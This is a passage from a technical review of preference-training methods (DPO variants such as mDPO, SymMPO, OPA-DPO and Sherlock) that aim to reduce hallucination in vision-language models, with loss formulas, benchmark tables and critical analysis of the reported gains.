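The anchor loss discourages the drop in the preferred answer's probability that DPO allows. For the two earlier cases with the same DPO loss, it is 0.47 when the log-ratios are +5 and −3, and 0.74 when they are −1 and −9.

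### Results on two base models

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with mDPO, using the same 10,000 pairs and the same settings. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 58 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 56 | 7.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 42 | 4.9 | 67.4 |
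| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 57 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 65 | 6.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 54 | 4.4 | 52.4 |

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so each question changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. LLaVA's improvement from 57% before preference training to 54% is a difference of three questions. The improvement over DPO is much larger, partly because DPO had made LLaVA worse.

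Bunny's improvement may come partly from shorter descriptions, since its coverage fell by about eight points. But the share of named objects that were wrong also halved, which shorter descriptions alone wouldn't cause unless they mainly left out the objects the model was least confident about. LLaVA's improvement is easier to interpret because its coverage stayed at about 52% while its CHAIR score fell from 7.4% to 4.4%.

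About half of mDPO's overall gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false premise about the image, which make up an eighth of the benchmark. Bunny's average score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. That fits the purpose of the conditional term, because a model can't reject a false premise without checking it against the image. On questions about attributes, Bunny's score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08 after mDPO.

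Removing either new term raised Bunny's hallucination rate, from 42% to 53% without the conditional term and to 48% without the anchor. Adding both terms to DPO raised its average score by 0.68, more than the sum of their separate gains (0.22 for the conditional term and 0.08 for the anchor). This is probably because the conditional loss is also relative. A model can reduce it by making the preferred answer less probable under both images, as long as the probability falls faster under the altered one, and the anchor discourages this.

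### Choosing the altered image

For $m'$, Wang and colleagues used a random crop of "less than 20%" of the original image. They seem to mean that the crop keeps less than a fifth of the image, since they note that it contains too little visual information. They compared this choice with others on Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for objects that aren't in the picture. After training with these crops, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained such an object, compared with 33.7% for crops of 20 to 50% and 40.7% for a different, random picture, which a model can too easily tell apart from the original.

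Feng and colleagues try to remove the evidence more precisely. They make several copies of the original image, each with a different random mask of the same size, and keep the copy whose CLIP embedding is least similar to the original's, on the theory that its mask hides the most important content.

When an image is visibly damaged, the model can learn to recognise the damage instead of checking the answer against the scene. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, extend this criticism to retrieved and computer-generated pictures, which often differ from the original in style or background. They use an image editor to change only one detail, then rewrite the answer to match. Their dataset has 19,453 such edits, more than half of them to attributes such as colour.

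It is uncertain how much carefully choosing the rejected image helps. *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared five kinds of rejected image in otherwise identical training. Hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench ranged from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of about three questions. The carefully matched images tied with simple crops.

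### Why Z no longer cancels

In DPO, $Z$ cancels because both responses are to the same image and question, but the conditional term uses two images. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, wrote out the reward difference in full:

$$r(x,m,y_w) - r(x,m',y_w) = \underbrace{\beta\,[\rho(y_w \mid m) - \rho(y_w \mid m')]}_{u} + \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{Z(x,m)}{Z(x,m')}}_{c}.$$

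The conditional loss keeps $u$ and omits $c$. Deng and colleagues raise the same objection.

Omitting $c$ changes the weight each pair gets in training. With $c$ included, the pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-(u+c))$; without it, the factor is $\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training $u$ is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be 0.27 if $c$ were 1 and 0.73 if $c$ were −1. The direction of each pair's gradient stays the same, because $c$ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. Training therefore gives some pairs too much weight and others too little, and nobody can compute $c$ to correct this.

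One reply to the objection is to choose a version of the reward that makes $Z$ equal to 1 for every input, so that $c$ is 0. This is possible because adding to every reward an amount that depends only on the question and the image leaves all preferences between responses unchanged. But the reply also assumes that preferences between images follow this particular version of the reward, which comparisons between responses can't confirm. The conditional term then looks like a reasonable training signal with a weaker justification than DPO's own.

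Deng and colleagues put both images into one prompt, with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Both responses then have the same input, which restores the cancellation. Because users normally supply one image, the method adds another loss that carries the preference over to single-image prompts.

### Two images, each with its own answer

Liu and colleagues instead return to comparing responses. Their method, SymMPO, pairs each image with the most similar one in the dataset, as measured by CLIP, and obtains a correct answer to the same question for each. Let $y$ be the correct answer for image $m$, and $y'$ the correct answer for image $m'$. The model should prefer $y$ when it has $m$, and $y'$ when it has $m'$:

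$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y \mid m) - \rho(y' \mid m)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y' \mid m') - \rho(y \mid m')]\big).$$

Each comparison involves a single image, so $Z$ cancels in both.

The symmetry also penalises preferences that don't depend on the image, whereas mDPO's conditional term only fails to reward them. Suppose again that neither the model nor its reference uses the image, and that training has raised the log-ratio of $y$ to 8 above that of $y'$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first half of the loss is 0.37 and the second is 1.17, for a total of 1.54. With no preference, the total would be 2 ln 2, or 1.39, and any preference the model learns from the text alone raises the loss above that.

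SymMPO adds a margin-consistency loss, the squared difference between the two margins in the formula (without the factor $\beta$). Liu and colleagues reason that when two images are nearly alike, the model should prefer the right answer by about the same amount for both. The full method also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and uses anchors for both correct answers.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 prompts. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 71.3% with DPO, 80.6% with mDPO and 82.6% with SymMPO. But DPO did best on Object HalBench, with hallucinations in 12.9% of descriptions, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. The pattern was the same for the 13-billion-parameter model. They suspect the cause is their training data, which relied on machine-written captions that contain few fine details.

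The data may well matter more than the objective here. After training with plain DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 49.0% of its Object HalBench descriptions in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and in 12.9% in this experiment. Training settings also differed, but no change of objective within these experiments changed the score as much.

It is unclear from the ablations which part of SymMPO helps. Removing the pairwise loss, SymMPO's main idea, raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 42.7% to 50.0%. Removing the margin-consistency loss, which has a weight of only 0.0001, raised it more, to 54.2%. The four-point difference between the two ablations amounts to about four questions, so it may be noise.

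JoMPO, Kim and Yoon's method, also uses two images with an answer for each, and adds a ranking in which the correct answer should be most probable with the matching image, less probable with no image, and least probable with the mismatched one. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to ranked lists. If the three log-ratios are equal, as they would be if both the model and the reference ignored images, the probability of the correct order is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the loss is ln 6, about 1.79.

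Kim and Yoon searched about 17 million images for pairs that score as nearly identical under CLIP but as different under DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. Such pairs often differ in a detail that CLIP-based models miss, such as which way a butterfly faces. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for about 5,000 pairs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JoMPO reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination to 12.3%, compared with 28.3% for DPO on the same data and 26.0% for an mDPO-style method that used cropped images. Its coverage on AMBER was about the same as DPO's.

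The method also worsened some results. LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA, where many questions don't depend on a picture, fell from 68.5% to 63.7%. On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 54.5% to 23.5%, but object coverage also fell, from 72.1% to 62.0%.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes the same failure of DPO on pathology slides, where the loss falls without the model using the tissue in the image. Its method, Pair-DPO, takes a similar approach by adding a second slide with the opposite verified finding. The second slide is real rather than edited because nobody can faithfully edit an image of billions of pixels.

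### Grading the strength of the evidence

Zou and colleagues start from the observation that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. When they used LLaVA-1.5's own attention to magnify the relevant region, its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 49.3% to 58.1%. Their method, OPPO, tries to build this benefit into the model. It uses three versions of each picture: one that enlarges the region the model attends to, the original, and one with heavy noise. The same correct answer should become more probable with each step up in quality:

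$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\rho(y_w \mid m^{+}) - \rho(y_w \mid m)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\rho(y_w \mid m) - \rho(y_w \mid m^{-})]\big).$$

$m^{+}$ is the magnified version and $m^{-}$ the noisy one. The log-ratio for the original appears once with each sign. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the gradients from these two terms cancel at the start of training, so the ordering loss at first acts only on the altered versions. OPPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss and terms that concentrate on the words where the two answers differ. Liu and colleagues' objection about $Z$ also applies to the ordering loss, because it compares different images.

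The magnified region seems to matter. Zou and colleagues grouped test questions by how much of the model's attention fell on the part of the image containing the answer. OPPO's advantage over DPO on POPE was 1.1 points in the group with the least attention there and 4.2 points in the group with the most. But OPPO widened the gap between accurate and hallucinated answers by 0.50 with the image and 0.51 without it, compared with 0.44 and 0.53 for DPO. Even with an objective built around visual evidence, most of the learned preference remained without the image.

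### How large the gains over mDPO are

The table gives MMHal-Bench hallucination rates, in percent, from the three papers' own comparisons. In the JoMPO rows, the mDPO column is for Kim and Yoon's version with cropped images.

| New method and base model | No training | DPO | mDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.4 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
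| JoMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61 | 52 | 50 | 43 |
| JoMPO, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52 | 47 | 48 | 39 |
| OPPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.2 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 52.0 |
| OPPO, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 40.6 | 45.8 | 40.6 | 39.5 |
| OPPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5 | 27.0 | 27.2 | 25.4 |

SymMPO and JoMPO beat mDPO by four to nine points on the two LLaVA-1.5 models. OPPO's 13-point lead over mDPO on LLaVA-1.5 is less certain, because seven of the other mDPO scores that Zou and colleagues list for this model are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in 2024 for a version trained on different data. On the two newer base models, OPPO leads by only one or two points, a difference of one or two questions.

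mDPO itself does worse here than in the original paper. Wang and colleagues found that it beat DPO by 14 points on Bunny and 11 on LLaVA, but in six of these seven rows the two are within two points of each other. Other measures favour mDPO more clearly. On LLaVA-NeXT, for example, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination was 38.3% with DPO and 28.6% with mDPO. The conditional term probably does help, but by an amount that varies a great deal with the data, the base model and the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-VL, none of the methods changed much.

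### Sensitivity without an answer for bad images

mDPO and OPPO train a model to find the right answer less probable when the image is worse, but they don't specify what it should answer instead. Suppose a model gives "a toaster" a probability of 0.6 both for the original photo and for a nearly blank crop, and training cuts the second figure to 0.2. The other 0.4 could go to "I can't tell" or to "a kettle", and the conditional loss would be the same.

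SymMPO and JoMPO do supply an answer for the second image, but only because that image shows something. When Liu and colleagues used black images instead, SymMPO did worse than mDPO, and they suggest that a black image has no meaningful target response. Zou and colleagues had a related problem when they blacked out the relevant region to make OPPO's weakest version. Results were worse than with noise, and they call the objective "ill-posed" in this case because the model can only guess. The model could abstain instead, but the training pairs don't teach it to.

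Greater sensitivity didn't help with degraded documents either. KIE-HVQA is a benchmark of questions about identity cards and invoices that are blurred, low in contrast or partly hidden. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the model scored 43.5% before preference training, 29.0% after DPO, 27.8% after mDPO and 31.6% after OPPO. They attribute the fall partly to the benchmark's long instructions, which a small model may follow less well after further training. Plain DPO caused a similar loss, so the image terms can't be the main reason for it.

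The conditional term can also train the model to respond wrongly to mild damage. If the question is about the colour of the sky, a small crop of sky still supports the original answer, yet the loss pushes down that answer's probability given the crop, relative to its probability given the full image. Training for robustness needs pairs with the opposite aim, in which the answer stays the same as long as the damaged image still contains the evidence for it.

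## Learning from the model's own answers and corrections

In several of the experiments on image-dependent preferences, the training data changed the results more than the objective did. The preferred answers in a dataset can come from people, a stronger model such as GPT-4V, or the model being trained. Answers from people or a stronger model are more likely to be right, but the model being trained might almost never write them itself, and some researchers argue that DPO can't teach such answers.

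### On-policy and off-policy answers

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model that chooses outputs. Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m) > \epsilon$, and off-policy otherwise. This is looser than the usual meaning in reinforcement learning, where on-policy data must come from the current version of the model and so stops being on-policy after each update.

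A fixed probability threshold doesn't work well for whole answers. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA-1.5-7B to generate preferred answers with an average perplexity of 1.76, or a typical token probability of 0.57. At that rate, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, even though the model wrote it. In practice, researchers compare average log-probabilities per token.

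POVID and HALVA insert errors into good answers, so the rejected answers contain mistakes that the model might never make. In RLHF-V and HA-DPO, people or stronger models correct the model's own answer, so the rejected answer is on-policy but the preferred one may not be. In RLAIF-V, the model writes both answers and a second model chooses between them. Both answers are on-policy, but the preferred one may still contain a hallucination.

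### Whether DPO can teach an unfamiliar answer

Yang and colleagues argue from the KL term in the objective behind DPO, to which a single answer $y$ contributes $\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. If the reference probability goes to zero while the new probability stays above zero, this contribution grows without limit, so they conclude that a model trained on this objective can never learn the answer. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They use the objective's exact solution, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. If that factor is bounded, a probability near zero stays near zero.

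Both arguments hold in the limit, but a language model gives every possible answer some probability, and the cost of learning a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose the right answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, all other answers have equal rewards, and $\beta = 0.1$. In the exact solution, the right answer reaches a probability of one half when its reward is higher by

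$$\beta \ln 10^6 \approx 1.38.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer such an answer about 80% of the time, so its advantage doesn't have to be extreme. Long answers in an unfamiliar style are harder to learn because small differences between tokens' log-probabilities add up. If the average log-probability per token is 0.5 lower than for the model's own answer, the gap over 100 tokens is 50. Closing that gap takes a reward advantage of 5.

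Zhang and colleagues also argue that the gradient vanishes because, as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$ approaches zero, the implicit reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}$ goes to infinity and the pair loses its weight in training. This can't happen at the first step, when both log-ratios are 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, no matter how improbable its preferred answer is.

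Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight starts at 0.5, but say that after the first update the log-ratio becomes large and the weight collapses while the preferred answer is still too rare to appear in practice. This can happen with very rare answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.05 once the preferred answer's log-ratio is about 29 above the rejected answer's. An answer that began with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ could gain that much and still have a probability below 10⁻¹⁷. But a one-in-a-million answer can gain at most 13.8 before its probability reaches 1, and its pair would still have a weight of 0.2 if the rejected answer's probability hadn't changed.

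The loss can also fall because the rejected answer becomes less probable, which may have happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They measured the average log-probability of 200 heavily revised answers and found almost no change after DPO. If those answers had become probable enough to make their own gradients vanish, the increase should have been noticeable, although an increase spread over a long answer would look small per token. The measurement is stronger evidence that DPO failed to teach the answers than it is for the proposed reason.

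### OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues' remedy, on-policy alignment (OPA), changes the model before DPO begins. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions about images.
2. GPT-4V, which also receives a reference answer, scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers, through a low-rank adapter, makes both more probable.
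4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model.

The DPO step trains the model to prefer the corrected and reference answers over the original one, and gives more weight to the sentences with errors. It also uses mDPO's anchor and a version of its conditional term with 30% of the altered image's pixels masked. Without the conditional term, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

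Yang and colleagues trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with a hallucination on AMBER and Object HalBench, and the AMBER coverage, also as a percentage.

| Model | Training | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| 7B | DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
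| 7B | Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| 13B | None | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| 13B | Fine-tuning only | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| 13B | DPO only | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| 13B | Both | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

Using both steps was clearly better than using either alone. On the 7B model, shorter descriptions can't explain the advantage over DPO alone, because coverage was almost the same. But the full method made the models more cautious. On the hardest set of POPE questions, the 7B model answered yes less often and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

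DPO reduced hallucinations even without prior fine-tuning, so the results don't support the strong claim that off-policy answers are useless for it. On AMBER, DPO reduced the 7B model's hallucinations by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it. If fine-tuning had made unlearnable answers learnable, the second reduction would probably have been larger. The 13B results fit the theory better, with reductions of 4.3 points without fine-tuning and 8.6 points after it. On Object HalBench, DPO removed more points without fine-tuning at both sizes, but there were also more hallucinations to remove.

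Most of the change in the model came from the fine-tuning. For the 7B model, the average KL divergence per token was 0.276 between the fine-tuned model and the original, but only 0.025 between the final model, after DPO, and the fine-tuned one. Yang and colleagues attribute the small change during DPO to the KL constraint. But their DPO step also used a starting learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate for fine-tuning, so the model might have learned more of the corrected answers if the DPO learning rate had been higher.

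### A controlled comparison of preferred answers

Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of the preferred answers' source more directly. They first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with reference answers as the preferred responses, then ran a second round of DPO in two versions. Both versions used the model's own hallucinated answers as the rejected responses. For the preferred responses, one version used the model's own answers and the other used reference answers from the dataset.

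| After training | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, model's own answers | 13.7% | 34% |

The model's own answers worked much better, with a lead of 14 points on MMHal-Bench, or about 13 questions. Training on the reference answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which again suggests that off-policy data are less effective but still useful. The reference answers may also have differed in length or detail, so familiarity might not explain the whole gap.

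Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the gap. They show that an off-policy update doesn't make other correct tokens more likely relative to a dominant hallucinated token. For example, if the model wrongly outputs "three" and the training answer uses "2", the update would not make "two" more likely relative to "three". But the result as stated excludes "2" itself, the token that training is meant to promote, so it doesn't prove that the hallucinated token must remain the most likely one.

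Choosing a preferred answer that was correct mattered as much as choosing one familiar to the model, because training on the model's own unchecked answers can reinforce its mistakes. Yu and colleagues sampled five answers per question and detected hallucinations with a trained classifier that also saw the reference answer. They discarded questions for which all five answers or none contained hallucinations. When they kept those questions, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 34% to 65%, far worse than when they trained on reference answers, even though all the preferred responses were still on-policy.

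This filter also removes many of the questions on which the model most needs training. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, five independent samples have only a 23% chance of including a correct answer. An outside correction can supply an answer in the other cases, which is the main reason to keep using off-policy data despite its lower efficiency.

### How far corrected pairs are from the model's preferences

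Zhang and colleagues used a score called implicit preference strength to measure how far human corrections are from a model's existing preferences. They don't give a formula, but they treat a large negative value as a sign that a preference pair conflicts with the base model. They compared corrections from RLHF-V with two kinds of pairs that their method, P2-DPO, generates. "Focus" pairs are meant to improve how the model reads the region it attends to, and "robustness" pairs to make it less sensitive to noise.

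| Source of pairs | Average strength | Standard deviation | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | −58.5 | 147.1 | 68.3% |
| P2-DPO focus pairs | +12.4 | 25.6 | 8.5% |
| P2-DPO robustness pairs | +45.6 | 60.6 | 44.2% |

The averages differ greatly, but the scores within each group also vary widely. Nearly a third of the human corrections scored zero or higher, and 44.2% of the robustness pairs scored below zero. If the score is a difference in log-probability, as the description suggests, it doesn't measure only whether an answer is on-policy, because two very improbable answers could still have a score near zero. A positive score would mean that the model already favours the better answer, which makes the pair easy to learn but perhaps leaves less to learn from it.

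P2-DPO's answers are also only loosely on-policy, because the model generates many of them from altered images. For a focus pair, it generates the preferred answer with an enlarged view of the relevant region and the rejected answer with that region partly erased. For a robustness pair, the rejected answer comes from a noisy image, and the preferred answer comes from the original image through a decoding method that amplifies the differences between the two. An answer that is likely given the image it was generated from may be much less likely given the image used in training.

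Self-generated labels can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare 5,733 of their pairs with human answers, and it flagged 510 in which the preferred answer was poor or worse than the rejected one. Their filter, based on fluency and log-probability, removed 236 of these. The remaining 274 doubtful pairs made up about 5% of the 5,446 pairs in the training set.

### Corrections as training data

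"Self-correction" can mean that a model corrects an answer to create training data or that it revises an answer for a user. Corrections made for training can draw on tools and checks that won't be available when the model later answers users.

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents AVES-DPO, a method that trains a model on its own corrected image descriptions. The model describes an image, and software splits the description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check whether each object is present. Two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, check the attributes, the relations and any objects on which the detectors disagree. The model in training then rewrites its description according to the results and adds missing details. The new version goes through the same checks, and Lim and colleagues discard any example that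 still fails after three attempts for the 7B model or five for the 13B model. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected description to the original.

The wording is therefore the model's own, but much of the evidence comes from outside the model. Lim and colleagues' table lists the feedback as "Self", which is misleading because the judges include models more than twice the size of the largest model being trained.

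Keeping the model's wording seems to make the corrections easier to learn. On 200 examples, the average log-probability per token was much lower for GPT-4V's corrections than for the original answers, while for the self-written corrections the difference was centred near zero. Lim and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,200 pairs of each type. Before training, 51.4% of the model's Object HalBench descriptions contained hallucinations. Training on GPT-4V's corrections reduced this to 38.4%, and training on the self-written ones reduced it to 12.2%.

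That comparison probably overstates the value of familiar wording, because the self-written corrections had to pass repeated checks and Lim and colleagues describe no such filter for GPT-4V's. GPT-4V hallucinated in 29.0% of descriptions on the same benchmark, so some of its corrections may have contained errors. The AVES-DPO model's descriptions also included less, with AMBER coverage falling from 50.5% to 40.8%. On MMHal-Bench, the model's hallucination rate fell only from 57% to 53%, a difference of about four questions.

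### Training on the metric

A checker that helps build training pairs shouldn't also provide the main evidence that training worked. CHAIR-DPO (2025), for example, builds preference pairs with CHAIR, a metric that researchers also use to score the trained model. In the earlier kitchen example, a rule that always prefers the lower CHAIR score would choose the description that mentioned only a toaster and a kettle. A model trained on many such choices could improve its score just by naming fewer things.

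CHAIR's mistakes would also carry over from training to testing. If the annotators overlooked a spoon, CHAIR would count "spoon" as a hallucination both when choosing the preferred answer and when testing the trained model. A model that learned to leave out the kinds of objects annotators often miss would score better without becoming more accurate. Testing on new images doesn't solve this if their object lists have the same gaps.

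AVES-DPO uses object detectors instead of CHAIR. Its results on a 13B model show why testing for object hallucinations alone is not enough. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 50.4% to 11.3%, the best result in Lim and colleagues' comparison. But the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 54% to 58%, and the score on MME, a test of general perception, fell from 1,528 to 1,364. On MME's text-reading questions, the score fell from 132.5 to 72.5. The training taught the model more than to name fewer objects, since accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations rose from 63.0% to 77.5%.

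### Revising an answer in use

Revision for a user is harder because the model usually has no reference answer or outside checker. Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Sherlock*, studied this kind of revision in vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They first inserted an error into an early step of the reasoning and let two existing models, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, continue. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, only about 10% of continuations contained words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. Among those, LLaVA-CoT reached the right answer 27.9% of the time and VL-Rethinker 63.8%.

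One example in the instructions for inserting errors changes the side lengths read from a triangle diagram. A model could notice the mistake by checking the diagram again, since it is still in the input. The low accuracy suggests that these models mostly continued from the false text.

Sherlock trains Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, to revise its answers in three stages:

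1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer directly and to turn a weaker answer into a better one. The better answers come from an annotated dataset, and an early version of the model writes the weaker ones.
2. Preference training uses reasoning that goes wrong partway through. Software cuts a good chain of reasoning at a random point, and the model completes it while looking at a noisy image. The new ending becomes the rejected one.
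3. The model then answers 5,000 unlabelled questions and revises each answer three times. If the three revisions reach the same conclusion, the last becomes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer again comes from a noisy image. Ding and Zhang run this stage twice.

The correction loss raises the probability that the model improves a poor ending or keeps a good one, and lowers the probability that it repeats a poor ending or spoils a good one. The loss compares only the text after the cut, so the model isn't penalised for earlier steps that were already sound.

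The method also adjusts $\beta$ to the expected difference in quality between the two endings:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{4\left(0.5 + (i/n)^{\,0.5+\epsilon/2}\right)}.$$

Here $i$ is the stage of reasoning at which the cut falls, $n$ is the number of stages, and $\epsilon$ is the noise level, between 0 and 1. With four stages and maximum noise, $\beta$ is 0.33 for a cut at the first stage and 0.17 for a cut at the last. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference, so updates are more cautious for the pairs with the widest gaps in quality.

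Sherlock averaged 64.1 across eight benchmarks with direct answers and 65.4 after three rounds of revision. The original Llama model averaged 58.7. Three other reasoning models built on it averaged between 63.2 and 63.9 with direct answers, and none improved on average when asked to revise. LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.4 to 48.2, though Ding and Zhang attribute this to a prompt that didn't match its training format.

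Revision improved Sherlock's average score slightly, and extra attempts could account for much of the gain. Generating eight direct answers and taking the most common one raised the average to 65.1, 0.3 points below revision, though revision took half the computing time. Revision had a clearer advantage on HallusionBench, where it raised the score from 48.7 to 51.2, while voting raised it to 49.3.

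### Whether revision adds evidence

When Sherlock revises an answer, it receives the same image and question along with its previous answer, so it has no new evidence about the scene. Revision can still help if the first attempt failed to use evidence that was already there, much as magnifying the relevant region helped LLaVA-1.5 read text it had misread. But a better answer doesn't prove that the model used the image again when revising.

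In one of Ding and Zhang's examples, Sherlock was asked the colour of the text on a slide, which was white. It first answered grey and repeated that answer in two revisions before switching to white in the third. In its reasoning before the switch, it described the text as a light, neutral colour that stood out from the blue background. It had said nearly the same thing in its first answer, so the change doesn't appear to come from a new observation.

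Outside feedback can add evidence if it is good enough. Critiques from Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised Sherlock's average from 64.1 to 64.9, while critiques from two weaker models lowered it to 62.9 and 63.2. On MathVista, a separate verifier raised accuracy after revision from 54.0% to 55.9% and cut computing time by about a third, because revision stopped once the verifier accepted an answer. Lim and colleagues' checks had a larger effect on image descriptions. When LLaVA-1.5-13B used these checks to revise its answers, before any preference training, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 50.4% to 25.4%.

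These methods don't help much if the model and its checkers have only a damaged image. Repeated attempts don't make a blurred number plate readable. Revision could even strengthen a bad guess, because the first answer becomes part of the text the model reads. In Barua and colleagues' weighted sum, blur reduces the visual evidence while supporting text keeps its full weight. They tested passages written by others, not a model's own answers, but the same imbalance seems likely there.

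Agreement between revisions isn't a reliable safeguard here. If a model is given a blank image and asked "How many strings does this guitar have?", it may answer "six" every time. The three revisions would agree, and Sherlock's third training stage would accept the last one as a preferred answer.

The noise in Sherlock's training doesn't prepare the model for this situation either. The model receives noisy images only when it writes rejected answers, and the preference loss then uses the clean image. Sherlock's revision instructions let the model refine its previous answer or write a new one, but don't mention that the image might not support any answer.

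## Keeping the answer stable when the image is degraded

Revising an answer can't recover evidence that an image has lost, but mild damage often leaves the evidence intact, and then the answer should stay the same. Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of this stability. Erol cites MMRobust-Bench, a study of 14 visual corruptions on seven benchmarks, which found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), four open vision-language models scored between 92.5% and 94.2% on clean inputs, but between 41.3% and 59.9% under adverse conditions, which included blurred images and distracting documents.

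### Robustness as a preference

Preference training can aim at stability directly. Let $\tilde m$ be a noisy copy of image $m$. The model answers the same question once with each image, which gives a clean-image answer $y$ and a noisy-image answer $\tilde y$. Training then treats the clean-image answer as the better response to the noisy image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y \mid \tilde m) - \rho(\tilde y \mid \tilde m)]\big).$$

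The loss conditions both answers on the same noisy image, so $Z$ cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. The pairs need no human labels because the answer generated from the clean image is always preferred, even when it is wrong. If the model mistakes a bread bin for a toaster in the clean photo, this loss makes the mistake more stable. If the two answers are identical, their log-ratios cancel and the pair contributes no gradient.

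### How P²-DPO builds its pairs

Zhang and colleagues use this loss for the robustness pairs in P²-DPO, degrading the images with Gaussian noise. The method's focus pairs instead contrast an answer from the original image plus a crop of the relevant region with an answer from the image with that region partly erased. They take the images and questions from RLHF-V but don't use its human corrections.

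To find the region, the model first answers the question using a prompt that tells it to locate the relevant part of the image. Software then maps the answer's attention onto the image, slides boxes of several sizes over the map, and keeps the box that stands out most from its surroundings.

The decoding method behind the preferred answer in a robustness pair is called contrastive decoding. It works on logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At each token it combines the logits from the two images:

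$$\ell = (1+\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Suppose "toaster" has a logit of 3.0 with the clean image and 1.0 with the noisy one, while "fridge" has 2.8 and 3.0. The combined logits are 3.20 and 2.78. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "toaster" would rise from 55% to 60%. The method considers only tokens that are already plausible given the clean image. Otherwise an implausible token could gain probability just because the noisy image made it even less likely.

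### The added loss and the weighting

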